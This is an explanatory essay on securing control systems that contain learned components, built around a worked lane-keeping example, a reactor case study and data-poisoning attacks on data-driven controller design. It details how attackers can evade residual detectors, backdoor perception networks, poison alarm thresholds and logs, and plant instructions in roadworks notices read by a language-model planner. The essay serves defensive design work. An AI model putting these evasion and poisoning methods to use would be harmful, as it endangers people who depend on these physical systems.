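# Attack, detection and defence in the design of control systems with learned components

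## Control loops, attacks on them, and what changes when a part is learned

A control system keeps a physical quantity near a target value by repeatedly measuring it and acting on it. Thermostats do this for room temperature, refinery controllers for pressure and flow, and lane-keeping systems for a car's position on the road. Engineers call the physical process being controlled the plant, whether it is a refinery or a car. Sensors measure the plant, a controller (almost always a computer) calculates a command from the measurements, and actuators such as valves, motors and steering gear carry out the command. This changes the plant, and the controller uses measurements of the change to calculate its next command, forming a feedback loop. A physical process that computers measure and control in this way is called a cyber-physical system.

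Feedback corrects errors that nobody foresaw. If wind pushes the car to the left, the sensor reports an offset and the controller steers right. The loop responds just as promptly to false information. If an attacker makes the sensor report a leftward drift while the car is in the middle of the lane, the controller still steers right and moves the car off center. Passwords and encryption can make that false report harder to send. Once someone has sent it, whether the car stays on the road depends on the dynamics of the car and its controller, which is a matter for control engineering.

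Control engineers find the worst attack, test what an alarm would detect, add a defence, and repeat the process on the changed system. They developed this design loop for plants whose physics is well understood. Many control loops now contain a learned component, whose input-output behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of deriving it from a model. It may be a neural network that turns camera pictures into a position, a steering policy trained in a simulator, a controller computed directly from recorded measurements, or a language model that sets targets for the rest of the system. Many learned components are also nonphysical components, meaning that no physical law constrains their behaviour. Engineers can use physics to identify a false pressure reading, because the pressure in a large tank cannot double in a tenth of a second, but they cannot use it to determine what a neural network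 should output for a given picture.

### Three questions and where they came from

According to a later account by Cárdenas, a computer-security researcher, security specialists and control engineers in 2007 each said that attacks on control systems were the other's job. The following year, Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry argued in *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems* that computer security had concentrated on protecting information and had not considered how attacks affect estimation and control algorithms, and through them the physical world. They set three research tasks: to understand what an intruder could do after gaining access, to detect attacks by comparing the plant's behaviour with what its physics predicts, and to design controllers that survive attacks.

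A well-known case from Maroochy Shire, Australia, shows why attacks on control systems are hard to notice. In 2000 a former employee of the contractor that had installed the shire's sewage controls used them to flood a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel with a million litres of sewage. The operators first suspected a leaking pipe. Even when they later saw valves opening without a command, they did not suspect an attack. They discovered the spoofed controllers only after months of logging.

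Cárdenas and colleagues also defined security mathematically. Their definition uses a safe set, which contains the plant states that count as safe, such as all water levels between a minimum and a maximum. The attacker can block any p communication channels for q units of time. The system is secure to level ε if, against every such attacker, the controller can find commands, using only the information that still reaches it, that keep the state in the safe set with probability at least 1 − ε at every step up to some horizon. The definition requires only that the plant stay safe under attack, not that it maintain comfort, efficiency or product quality.

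The discovery in 2010 of Stuxnet, a computer worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers and hid the changes from their operators, made attacks on control systems an urgent subject. In 2011, Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues studied attack, detection and defence on a simulated chemical reactor in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*. The reactor's pressure normally sits at 2,700 kilopascals and must stay below 3,000. The team falsified its sensors one at a time. When they held the pressure reading at its minimum, the controller turned down the purge valve, and the real pressure passed 3,000 kilopascals nearly twenty hours later. Falsifying either of the other two sensors never pushed the pressure past that limit, so an operator who can harden only one sensor should choose the pressure gauge.

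To detect attacks, they ran a linear model of the reactor alongside it and added up the differences between predicted and received measurements. With high thresholds, the detector caught attacks within a couple of hours and raised no false alarms in a thousand attack-free runs of forty hours each. After an alarm, the controller received the model's estimate instead of the suspect reading. When they halved the pressure reading and left the detector out, the reactor reached 3,000 kilopascals at hour 23. With the detector, the controller switched to the estimate at hour 10.7 and the pressure stayed safe. They then made the alarm deliberately oversensitive to check that responding to false alarms was not dangerous, and the pressure never rose above 2,794 kilopascals.

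The reactor is a somewhat favourable test of the method because it responds slowly and the linear model fits it well. Cárdenas and colleagues credited much of its resilience to expert design, in which designers repeatedly tried bad situations and changed the control loops after each one. This is the design loop, applied to faults before anyone applied it to attacks.

*A systems and control perspective of CPS security* (Dibaji, Pirani and colleagues, 2019) groups defences for cyber-physical systems (CPS) into prevention, resilience, and detection and isolation. Prevention works before an attack, mostly by denying the attacker information through encryption or randomisation. Resilience contains the impact and keeps operation as near to normal as possible. Detection and isolation find the source, cut out the corrupted parts and restore normal running. Its main argument, illustrated with Stuxnet,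 is that a system needs all three in layers, because detection alone leaves the plant exposed between the start of an attack and its discovery, and does not stop the same attack from happening again. *Toward AI-enhanced Design of Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sinopoli, 2021) later drew the stages as a cycle, from design through detection and isolation to response.

Dibaji and colleagues also warned against confusing attacks with faults. Faults occur at random, whereas an attacker may have learned the system's model, by eavesdropping or from public documents, and can use it to choose the most damaging moment and signal.

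### A vehicle in its lane

A small example makes the three questions calculable. Let x(k) be a vehicle's sideways offset from the centre of its lane, in metres, at step k, with ten steps a second. The safe set is every offset up to 1 m on either side. The offset follows

x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

where u is the steering correction and w stands for wind, ruts and other disturbances. The factor 1.1 makes the plant unstable: without steering, any offset grows by 10 per cent a step, so 10 cm becomes 1 m in about 24 steps, or two and a half seconds. A camera network, meaning a neural network that turns camera pictures into a position, reports

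y(k) = x(k) + v(k)

with error v, and the controller applies u(k) = −0.6y(k). The noises v and w have standard deviations of 0.1 m and 0.02 m. Both have mean zero, follow the normal distribution and are independent from one step to the next.

Combining the three equations gives x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.6v(k) + w(k). With feedback, the offset halves each step instead of growing by a tenth. Camera error keeps the vehicle jittering slightly, with a variance of (0.36 × 0.01 + 0.0004) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.0053, or a standard deviation of about 0.07 m. The edge of the safe set is almost fourteen standard deviations away, so without an attacker the vehicle practically never leaves its lane.

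The alarm works on the residual, the difference between a measurement and what a model predicted it would be. The previous measurement and the previous command together predict 1.1y(k−1) + u(k−1), so the residual is

r(k) = y(k) − 1.1y(k−1) − u(k−1)

Substituting the equations for x and y makes the true position and the steering cancel, and what remains is

r(k) = v(k) − 1.1v(k−1) + w(k−1)

The residual's variance is 0.01 + 1.21 × 0.01 + 0.0004 = 0.0225, so its standard deviation is 0.15 m. An anomaly detector is a rule that raises an alarm when a signal such as the residual looks unlike normal operation. The simplest rule is a threshold. Here the detector raises an alarm whenever the residual exceeds 0.45 m, or three standard deviations, in either direction. A normally distributed residual does this about 0.27 per cent of the time even when there is no attack, which causes a false alarm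 on about one step in 370, or roughly every 37 seconds.

A false alarm every 37 seconds would be intolerable, but raising the threshold to make false alarms rarer also makes the detector miss more attacks. Suppose an attacker suddenly adds 0.8 m to the camera's report. The residual on that step centres on 0.8 m, and the alarm stays silent only if noise lowers it by at least 0.35 m, or 2.33 standard deviations. The detector therefore catches the attack on that step about 99 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.6 m would lengthen the gap between false alarms to about 26 minutes, but would reduce the chance of catching the 0.8 m bias to about 91 per cent.

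The detector also gets just one good chance. On the next step both the new measurement and the prediction contain the false 0.8 m, the residual centres on 0.8 − 0.88 = −0.08, and the alarm is almost as quiet as before the attack. The vehicle, meanwhile, heads for an average offset of −0.96 m. It covers most of that distance in half a second, and from there ordinary noise pushes it past 1 m on nearly three steps in ten. (An attacker who brings in the bias slowly can avoid even that first large residual.)

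If the alarm does go off, the controller can fall back on the model's prediction, as in the reactor, but how long it can run that way depends on the plant. The reactor could do so for hours. In this system, any error in the estimate grows by a tenth each step, so an initial error of 0.1 m reaches 1 m in about two and a half seconds.

### What a learned part upsets

These calculations relied on four assumptions: the model of the plant is known, the map from the plant's state to the measurement is known, the controller is fixed in advance, and errors behave like noise.

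Computing a residual requires a prediction, which in turn requires the model in 1.1. Sinopoli also described standard detection as starting from a known dynamical model. Industry never quite met this condition. Cárdenas and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that deriving a model from physics is difficult for most industrial processes, and that engineers commonly estimate one from test data. This still gave engineers a model they could inspect and run beside the plant. Data-driven control computes the controller directly from recorded data, without first estimating a model. A review of security metrics, *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), lists the questions this raises: how to build a detector without a model, how to do so when no recording is free of attacks, and whether a worst-case analysis should assume the attacker has a model that the operator lacks.

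According to *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026), an attacker who alters the recordings used to design a controller can make the design procedure produce one that destabilises the plant. The classical frameworks have no counterpart to this attack. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) often have no explicit model either. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a detector for this case with a high-probability guarantee that holds only under an "information advantage" condition.

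The equation y = x + v is a fair description of a gauge, since the physics of the instrument ties the reading to the quantity. For a neural network that estimates an offset in metres from camera images, the equation is only an assumption. Nobody can write down the rule that turns the pixels into the offset, and the error may depend on shadows, worn paint or a pattern that somebody has placed in view. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) says that earlier work dealt with spoofed sensors and actuators, network attacks and insiders, and that AI modules for perception and planning give adversaries new inputs, models and tool outputs to manipulate. Hardening the perception model is not enough, because, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, the model may work correctly on measurements that somebody falsified before they reached it.

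The third assumption fails when software adjusts the controller while the system runs. *Stable but Unsafe* (2026) is about AI agents that set feedback gains (the 0.6 in the example is a gain), cost weights and reference signals at run time. It finds that security research has largely left this channel unexplored because it concentrated on false measurements and false commands. If the gain in the lane example rises from 0.6 to 2.05, the loop remains stable, because the offset is multiplied by 1.1 − 2.05 = −0.95 each step, so it switches sides but still shrinks. But each camera error now moves the vehicle by about twice the error's size, and the swings take a long time to die out. The standard deviation of the offset rises from 0.07 m to 0.66 m, and the vehicle spends about 13 per cent of its time outside the safe set. The residual does not change, because its calculation subtracts whatever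 command the controller actually sent. Its standard deviation is still 0.15 m, and the alarm still sounds every 37 seconds, as in normal operation.

The figure of 0.27 per cent holds only if the errors are normally distributed. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) traces a related weakness to classical control theory's assumption that disturbances are bounded. A changed payload or a vibration at the right frequency can push a drone's controller outside its designed range without any tampering with the software. An intelligent opponent is worse than a large disturbance. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) deals with runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control from an unverified controller to a verified fallback near the edge of safety. The paper surveys earlier guarantees and finds that they all assume the monitor's estimation error is either zero or random. If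 the error is random, the risk of failure over a given period can be bounded. But an attacker can make two different trajectories of the plant produce identical measurements, and then no error rate describes the situation and no such bound follows.

### Two literatures, half a loop each

*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a systematisation of nearly two decades of research on resilience in cyber-physical systems, identifies four structural gaps in the field, one of which concerns learned components. Most work on adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs crafted to fool trained models, leaves out what a wrong output does once it enters a feedback loop, while most control-theoretic work assumes fixed and interpretable controllers. Bulusu found little support for guarantees that combine neural network verification with the dynamics of the plant. These findings come from reading representative systems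 and grading coverage from low to high, so they are better evidence of where research effort has gone than of any count.

The lane example shows what neither half covers. Suppose tests show that the camera network misjudges the offset by 0.8 m in five of every thousand pictures. If the five are far apart, each one pushes the vehicle about 0.48 m off centre, the displacement halves at each following step, and no harm results. If the five come in a row, the vehicle ends up 0.93 m off centre before noise is added. The accuracy score is the same in both cases, but an attacker would choose the second. A control analysis that treats camera error as independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m gives that case a probability of practically zero.

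A second report, *BALLAST* (2026), comes from people who build defences. It criticises AI-based security tools for industry for treating the plant as an abstract source of data rather than a dynamical system with inertia and hard limits. It cites a review by Yin and Varga, who found that most such models optimise detection accuracy or speed and ignore the time within which a countermeasure must take effect to prevent physical damage. That time is about half a second in the lane example and was most of a day in the reactor example. *Physical AI* accordingly recommends that security tests cover the complete path from attack to physical action.

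One branch of control theory has worked on learned components for a decade, so "fixed and interpretable" is too sweeping a description of the field. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what prior knowledge each family of methods requires and what can then be proved. For example, a controller computed directly from data can be proved robustly stable, given a linear plant, sufficiently rich data and a bound on the noise. But these proofs treat uncertainty as a bounded or random disturbance, and a bound that holds for an uncompromised sensor may not hold for one under attack. There are also fewer guarantees for methods that assume less about the plant. Model-free reinforcement learning needs no knowledge of the dynamics, and the paper lists its closed-loop guarantees as "none intrinsic".

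## Listing the learned parts and stating what an attacker can change

Nobody can work out the worst attack on a control loop without first stating what the attacker can alter. For the chemical reactor one sentence was enough: the attacker could falsify one sensor at a time. A loop with learned parts needs a longer statement. Data shaped those parts before anyone installed them, and much of it may come from people who never go near the plant. A designer can find these people with an inventory, in five steps:

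1. Draw the loop, starting with the plant, sensors, controller and actuators, and add every computer or supplier that sends them data or software.
2. Mark every learned part. The candidates are perception, the state estimator (which works out the plant's condition from measurements), the controller, the planner, the anomaly detector and any automatic retraining.
3. For each part, record what flows into it during data collection, training, updates and operation.
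4. Beside each flow, name everyone who can write to it, including people who can do so only by changing what a sensor looks at.
5. Mark the trusted channels, meaning the measurements and data stores that the design assumes the attacker cannot alter, and write down the reason for each.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, provide a template for the drawing. They divide a robot or automated car into four layers: sensors and actuators; the operating system and message-passing software; perception, planning and control; and cloud services, which handle fleet recordings, training and over-the-air updates. They point out that the usual diagram, which runs from perception through planning to control, omits the cloud and the history of the data.

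For the second step, a part counts as learned if it would behave differently had someone supplied different data. This includes neural networks, gains that an engineer computed from recordings, and alarm thresholds set from last month's residuals. Such gains and thresholds are easy to miss because each is a single number.

### What an attacker knows, reads and changes

Control theory has had a compact description of attackers since Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, placed attacks in a space with three axes. These are the attacker's prior knowledge of the system, the signals the attacker can read, and the signals the attacker can change. Knowledge may cover the plant's model, the control algorithm and the detector, and may be only approximate. If K is that knowledge and I(k) is everything the attacker has read up to step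 k, the attack at step k is

a(k) = g(K, I(k))

where g is the attacker's policy, a rule that turns information into action. For a sensor attack, the controller receives y(k) + Γb(k) in place of the true measurements y(k). The attacker chooses b freely, but Γ is a matrix of zeros and ones that confines the changes to channels within the attacker's reach. The framework also allows direct attacks on the plant. In an earlier experiment on an irrigation system, for instance, researchers pumped water out while corrupting the level readings.

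Well-known attacks differ widely in what they need:

| Attack | Prior knowledge | Reads | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | None | Signals | Nothing |
| Denial of service | None | Nothing | Blocks signals |
| Replay | None | Records signals | Substitutes the recording for live signals |
| Bias injection | Limited model | Nothing | Adds a constant error |
| Zero-dynamics (moves the plant in a way its sensors do not show) | Exact plant model | Nothing | Actuator commands |
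| Covert (hides its own effect from the sensors) | Plant, controller and detector | All signals | All signals |

The 0.8 m attack on the lane vehicle is a bias injection. It requires write access to the camera's report and a rough idea of the steering gain. In *Bibliographical review on cyber attacks from a control oriented perspective*, Sánchez, Rotondo and colleagues (2019) caution that real attackers usually combine these idealised cases. The attackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 used stolen credentials, denial of service and altered firmware to prepare for the main attack, in which they took over the control system and opened circuit breakers.

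### What learned parts add

In this description, the attacker adds numbers to signals but leaves the functions that process them unchanged. An attacker who tampers with training changes a function itself. That attacker may act once, months before any harm, and need no access to the vehicle when the harm occurs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the usual reference for naming such access.

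Training data control is the ability to insert or alter training examples. NIST treats control over labels, the correct answers attached to the examples, separately because some attacks work without it. An attacker may also change labels without changing the inputs. In *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), an attacker of neural networks for electric-vehicle chargers and other grid equipment replaces the labels but leaves every sensor input intact, so checking the sensor data would not reveal the attack. The paper describes this attacker as having write access to the label pipeline. But the simulated attack also switches off the physics-based part of the training objective and raises the learning rate twentyfold, which requires control of the training code. NIST lists that separately as source code control, so a designer who recorded only label control would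 leave the training code unprotected.

Model control is the ability to change a network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who supplies a pretrained network has this control. Reading the weights also helps an attacker, who can then calculate a misleading input instead of searching for one. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker has almost none, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is in between.

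Query access is the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. An attacker with query access can try any picture, while one who can only read signals learns just what the network did with the pictures it happened to receive. Anyone who buys the same vehicle may be able to run such queries at home. Black-box attackers can also develop a misleading input on a substitute network and then use it against the real one.

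An attacker can alter the inputs of a model in use without touching a computer, by changing the scene in front of a sensor. NIST calls control over these inputs testing data control. In one of its examples, researchers made a vision network misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Backdoor attacks, which train a network to misbehave when a chosen pattern appears, usually require control of both the training data and the live input. The designer should therefore check whether the same person can contribute training pictures and place objects by the road. NIST's taxonomy has a separate branch for language models, in which text that the model reads is itself an attack route.

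### A genuine sensor and a manufactured condition

Authentication establishes that a message is original and that its sender is who it claims to be. It shortens the list of what an attacker can change, because a signed software update can come only from someone who can use the signing key. But it cannot establish that a message's content is a sound basis for control.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* illustrates this with a mobile network that uses reports from phones to balance its load. An attacker with enough phones can create real congestion in one cell, which the phones then report accurately. Every cryptographic check passes, and the network reacts as the attacker intended. The paper calls this attacker a truthful adversary, as distinct from a channel adversary, who writes false values, and an infrastructure adversary, who has compromised the base station. The distinction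 affects the defence because the monitor still receives the real state of the plant under a truthful attack and can hand over to a fallback controller in time, whereas it may not be able to under a channel attack.

A learned sensor blurs this distinction. Suppose someone paints a false line on the road, 0.8 m from the real one. The camera records it accurately, and the images reach the computer unaltered. If the network then mistakes the painted line for the real one, it sends the controller an offset that is wrong by 0.8 m, the same error a channel adversary could cause by altering the offset in transit. Encrypting the link from camera to computer would not stop this attack, so the inventory has to record who can influence the content of a flow as well as who can reach its cable.

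Industry rules often cover only the security of the channel. The same paper reviewed the security specifications of the O-RAN Alliance, which sets standards for mobile networks, and found controls that check whether components are authentic, authorised and intact, but none that check whether a control action suits the current state of the network. A compromised program can keep issuing commands for as long as it stays authorised.

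Sorting flows by who can write to them also helps the monitor tolerate falsified channels. Counters inside a base station respond to real traffic, but phone users cannot forge them. In the paper's six-cell model, three such counters raised the number of falsified channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

### How strong an attacker to assume

A designer can assume a worst-case attacker, who knows everything and can send any value through the channels within reach, or an attacker with limited resources. In the lane vehicle, a steady camera bias of b metres moves the average offset to 1.2b metres on the opposite side. A worst-case attacker can push the vehicle out of its lane by introducing a bias above 0.83 m slowly enough to avoid the alarm. Adjusting the alarm threshold can't prevent this, so a designer who assumes this attacker must add another measurement or restrict how the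 vehicle operates.

Now suppose paint and stickers never shift the camera's report by more than 0.3 m in tests. The average offset then stays within 0.36 m, and the remaining 0.64 m is nearly nine standard deviations of the normal jitter. The existing design is good enough without the second sensor, but that conclusion depends on the 0.3 m limit. An attacker who finds a pattern that shifts the report by 0.9 m moves the vehicle 1.08 m off centre. Limits like this have a poor record. According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences tested against weak attackers, and stronger attacks later broke them.

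Worst-case analysis also has gaps. Teixeira and colleagues observed that most earlier work assumed well-resourced attackers and left much of the attack space unexamined, including low-resource attacks that a detector could in principle catch but that set off no ordinary alarm. A designer with a limited budget also needs to know which attack to deal with first. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* grades attackers from opportunists with public tools, through those who build their own generative models, to insiders and people who compromise a supplier. For each threat, the assessor then estimates likelihood, impact, difficulty of detection and cost of defence. *FRAME* (2025) includes a questionnaire on which assessors rate tasks from very hard to very easy, such as collecting a dataset similar to the one that trained the model. These ratings help to rank threats, but they cannot support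 a guarantee, because a determined attacker may still carry out a task rated "hard".

Modelling limited attackers can also expose parts that a designer would have dismissed. In *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) describe an automated car by its driving states, such as lane keeping, decelerating, parking and stopped. In each state the attacker tries to force one action and succeeds with a given probability; otherwise the car does what it normally would. They then calculate the policy that gets the car into a target state soonest. Suppose the target is a stopped car, and the attacker can push it from lane keeping into either decelerating or parking with equal ease. If later attempts succeed half the time while the car is decelerating and a tenth of the time while it is parking, and failures leave it in the same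 state, stopping it takes two further attempts on average from decelerating and ten from parking. The attacker's best move during lane keeping therefore depends on models that lane keeping does not use, so an inventory of one driving state is not enough. The method is at an early stage, and Choi and colleagues assume the success probabilities instead of measuring them and leave out attacks that produce some third, unintended action.

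The safest compromise is for the designer to assume that the attacker knows the details of the model, and to state specifically what the attacker can access. Details of a model cannot be taken back once they leak. Engineers can restrict and inspect access, and a limit on it is credible if they can point to the lock, key or physical fact that enforces it.

### The lane vehicle's inventory

The lane vehicle's equations do not show where their numbers came from. Suppose engineers fitted the factor 1.1 and computed the gain of 0.6 from recorded drives, and a monthly job recalculates the 0.45 m alarm threshold from residuals that vehicles in service send back. A language model reads roadworks notices and sets the target position within the lane. A cloud service retrains the camera network each month on fleet pictures labelled by the current network. Each cell below gives the data flow, followed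 by the people who can write to it.

| Learned part | Data collection | Training | Update | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Road pictures: anyone who can alter the scene | Labels and pretrained weights: labelling firm, model supplier | New weights: retraining staff, holders of the signing key | Live pictures: anyone who can alter the scene |
| State estimator (factor 1.1) | Drive logs: test drivers, log-server staff | Fitting code: engineers, library suppliers | New factor: holders of the signing key | Camera output and steering command: anyone who can alter the scene or the onboard network |
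| Controller (gain 0.6) | Drive logs: test drivers, log-server staff | Design code: engineers, library suppliers | New gain: holders of the signing key | Camera output and target position: anyone who can alter the scene or the notices |
| Planner (language model) | Text and driving examples: authors of the text, data suppliers | Weights: model supplier | New weights or instructions: supplier, holders of the signing key | Roadworks notices: anyone who can publish one |
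| Detector (threshold 0.45 m) | Residuals from the fleet: anyone who can disturb those vehicles | Threshold code: engineers | Monthly recalculation: log-server staff | Camera output and steering command: anyone who can alter the scene or the onboard network |
| Automatic retraining | Uploaded pictures: anyone who can alter a scene the fleet passes | Labels from the current camera network: anyone who can mislead it | Training code: cloud staff, library suppliers | Schedule and acceptance test: cloud staff |

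The operation column contains only one measurement of the vehicle's position. The estimator, controller and detector all rely on the camera network's output, so one altered scene affects all three, and the vehicle has no trusted channel to check it against. The table also shows what each party can change. Log-server staff can change the estimator and the controller with a single edit to the drive logs, and can change the detector through the residual records. Anyone at the roadside can alter both the camera network's training data and its live input, and a backdoor requires access to both.

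### How an inventory goes wrong

Designers can easily leave the detector off the list of learned parts because they think of it as part of the defence. Olowononi, Rawat and Liu (2021), in *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems*, argued that learning algorithms used to secure a system must themselves withstand attack. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) studies such a case, a learned fault detector for a model power grid. The attacker works through the training data or the supply chain, and one goal is to suppress genuine alarms.

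An attacker can manipulate even a single learned threshold. If false residuals of 0.8 m, in both directions, make up about 3 per cent of the lane vehicle's records, the measured standard deviation rises from 0.15 m to 0.20 m. The monthly job then sets the threshold at 0.6 m, the looser setting, which misses more of the sudden attacks.

That attack comes through the update path, which is missing from any drawing made when the system was delivered. Automatic updating turns operating data into training data. *WAPP* (2026) notes that when a web firewall learns its rules from live traffic, anyone who can send traffic can try to influence the rules. For networks that keep learning in service, *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) lists several possible attackers: a malicious employee, an intruder on the database server, an outside training contractor, and someone who places misleading patches where a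 self-driving car will record them.

Updates can do harm without any attacker. Sánchez and colleagues recount that in 2008 a software update on one computer shut down a unit of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia for 48 hours. When the computer restarted, the control system treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water. In *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, Ali, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) treat a model trained or updated in the cloud as safety-relevant software, which needs validation before release, a way to return to the previous version, and an audit trail. The inventory also needs an entry for each of these safeguards, because an attacker who can write to the validation data can get a bad model approved.

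The hardest mistake to see on a drawing is treating two parts as independent when they are not. Suppose the designer gives the lane vehicle a second camera with its own network, and sets an alarm for when the two reported offsets differ by more than 0.42 m, three standard deviations of the difference between independent errors. A pattern that shifts one report by 0.8 m has a more than 99 per cent chance of setting off this alarm at each step, whereas the residual gave only one good chance of detection. But if both networks contain the same trained encoder, the stage that condenses a picture into a list of features, one pattern may shift both reports by 0.8 m. The difference then stays near zero, and the alarm is no more likely to sound than in normal operation.

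A designer can make the same mistake about ordinary errors. If each network badly misreads five pictures in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will fail on the same picture 25 times in a million. If they share an encoder, both could fail on as many as five pictures in a thousand, which is 200 times as often.

An attack can fool several sensors at once even if they are of different kinds or use separately trained networks. NIST cites attacks that mislead a model through all its types of input at once, and small changes to images that fool networks of different designs trained for the same task. The inventory should therefore list the pretrained weights and datasets used for each sensor, and the designer should measure how often the sensors fail together under attack before relying on one to check another.

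## Attacks on the data from which a controller is built

The harm that log-server staff can do by editing the lane vehicle's drive logs depends on how engineers compute a gain from those logs. Traditionally, engineers first fit a model, here the factor 1.1, and calculate the gain from it. In direct data-driven control, they skip the model and compute either a gain or a prediction of the plant's future from the recorded data. This appeals to them when a plant is too large or complicated to model. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) note in *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* that the predictive version has worked on quadrotors, power converters and building heating.

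### From recordings to a gain

Two lines of a drive log are enough to show the calculation. Leave out the noise and measure everything in centimetres:

| Offset now | Steering correction | Offset one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 10 |
| 10 | −11 | 0 |

The plant is linear, so engineers may scale the lines and add them. Adding half of each line gives a new line with offset 10, correction −6 and next offset 5. An engineer who wants every offset to halve should therefore set the correction to −0.6 times the offset. The vehicle already has this gain, and the engineer can find it without knowing the factor 1.1.

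The general method works the same way. Write the plant as x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), where x now lists n quantities and A and B are matrices of unknown numbers, and write the controller as u(k) = Kx(k). Put the recorded states side by side in a matrix X, the inputs in U and the states one step later in X₊. If the engineer finds a matrix of weights G such that XG = I and UG = K, then

X₊G = (AX + BU)G = A + BK

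and A + BK is exactly how the plant behaves under the controller. So the engineer searches for a G that makes X₊G stable and reads the gain off as UG.

If both lines of the log had used a correction of −1, no weighting of them could show what steering does. The inputs have to vary, and control theory has a condition for how much. Overlapping windows of the input record, each L steps long, form the columns of a Hankel matrix. The input is persistently exciting of order L if no row of this matrix is a weighted sum of the other rows. Order n + 1 suffices for the calculation above, provided the inputs can steer the plant to any state. With order n + L, every L-step run that the plant could produce is a weighted sum of recorded windows, which makes prediction from records possible.

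Real logs contain noise, so many different plants fit them. *Data-driven control of network systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to assume a bound on the noise and look for one controller that stabilises every plant that could have produced the logs. The guarantee covers the real plant only if it is in that set, and an attacker who edits the logs can shift the set so that it no longer contains the real plant.

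### The first experiments

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, say they were the first to analyse this kind of data poisoning. In their simulations, the plant was a flexible transmission, a standard benchmark, and the designer tuned a controller on 512 samples so that the loop would imitate a reference model. The attacker did not know the plant, but could read the data and knew what the designer was minimising. It searched for small edits to the data that would make the resulting controller worse. When the inputs varied randomly, edits of at most 10 per cent of the input record's overall size and 5.7 per cent of the output record's made 75.2 per cent of the simulated loops unstable, whereas adding random noise to the records had little effect.

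When the attacker did not alter the input record, almost no loop became unstable. Russo and Proutiere concluded that a strict integrity check on the inputs would reduce the impact of an attack. This advice is sound if the attacker has to keep the edits small, as theirs did, but it fails if the attacker can rewrite the output record freely.

### A shift that defeats every controller

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues leave the inputs untouched. Their attacker adds d times the current state to every recorded next state. With d = 2, the log becomes:

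| Offset now | Steering correction | Offset one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 30 |
| 10 | −11 | 20 |

These lines describe a vehicle with a factor of 3.1 instead of 1.1. A designer who wants the loop to multiply each offset by 0.2 will choose a gain of −2.9, since 3.1 − 2.9 = 0.2. On the real vehicle, the same gain gives a factor of 1.1 − 2.9 = −1.8. An offset of 10 cm becomes 18 cm on the other side, then 32, 58 and 105 cm, so the vehicle leaves its lane in four steps (0.4 seconds).

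The designer could not have chosen a gain that stabilises both a plant with factor 1.1 and one with factor 3.1. A loop is stable if its factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, so any single gain stabilises only plants whose own factors lie inside a band of width 2, excluding the endpoints. The gain of −2.9, for example, works for factors between 1.9 and 3.9. Since 1.1 and 3.1 are exactly 2 apart, no such band contains both.

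The theorem extends this to any number of states. The poisoned records fit a plant with A + dI in place of A, where I is the identity matrix. The designer picks K to make A + dI + BK stable, so all its eigenvalues (the factors by which the plant's natural patterns of motion grow each step) are smaller than 1 in magnitude. The real loop, A + BK, has the same eigenvalues minus d. If d is at least 2 in magnitude, they are all larger than 1 in magnitude, and the real loop is unstable. The attacker only needs to know that the designer wants a stable loop, and doesn't need to know the plant or the design method.

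Digge and colleagues also proved that if the size of d is below 2, some controller that stabilises the apparent plant will stabilise the real one too. But the designer has no reason to pick that controller. Suppose an attacker knows that designers of lane-keeping controllers always aim for a factor of 0.5. A shift of d = −0.5 makes the plant's factor look like 0.6, so the designer chooses a gain of −0.1, and the real loop gets a factor of 1.0, at which offsets no longer die out. A slightly more negative shift makes them grow. The attacker needs a shift of size 2 only when they don't know how the designer will choose the gain.

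The theorem assumes a linear plant without noise, sensors that measure every state variable, persistently exciting inputs, and an attacker who can rewrite the whole state record. The team tested the attack in simulation on a batch reactor with four states and two inputs, using 15 steps of data and d = −2. The design software reported success, but the real loop diverged, even with moderate random noise in the data. As the noise increased, the attacker needed a larger d to push every eigenvalue past 1, although one eigenvalue past 1 is enough to make a loop unstable.

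An engineer who plots the poisoned log has a good chance of noticing the attack. In the table above, the first line ends at 30 and the second starts at 10, which reveals the edit if the two steps were consecutive. A second version of the attack avoids this mismatch by rewriting the whole run, here as 10, 30, 82. But the record then grows by the false factor at every step, as it did in the team's simulation. At a factor of 3.1, an initial offset of 1 cm would grow to more than 200 km after 15 steps without steering. With d = −2 the lane record would shrink, but the vehicle would appear to jump across the centre line ten times a second. A program that only checks whether some linear plant fits the data would find a perfect fit in both cases.

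### An edit that leaves the alarm's score unchanged

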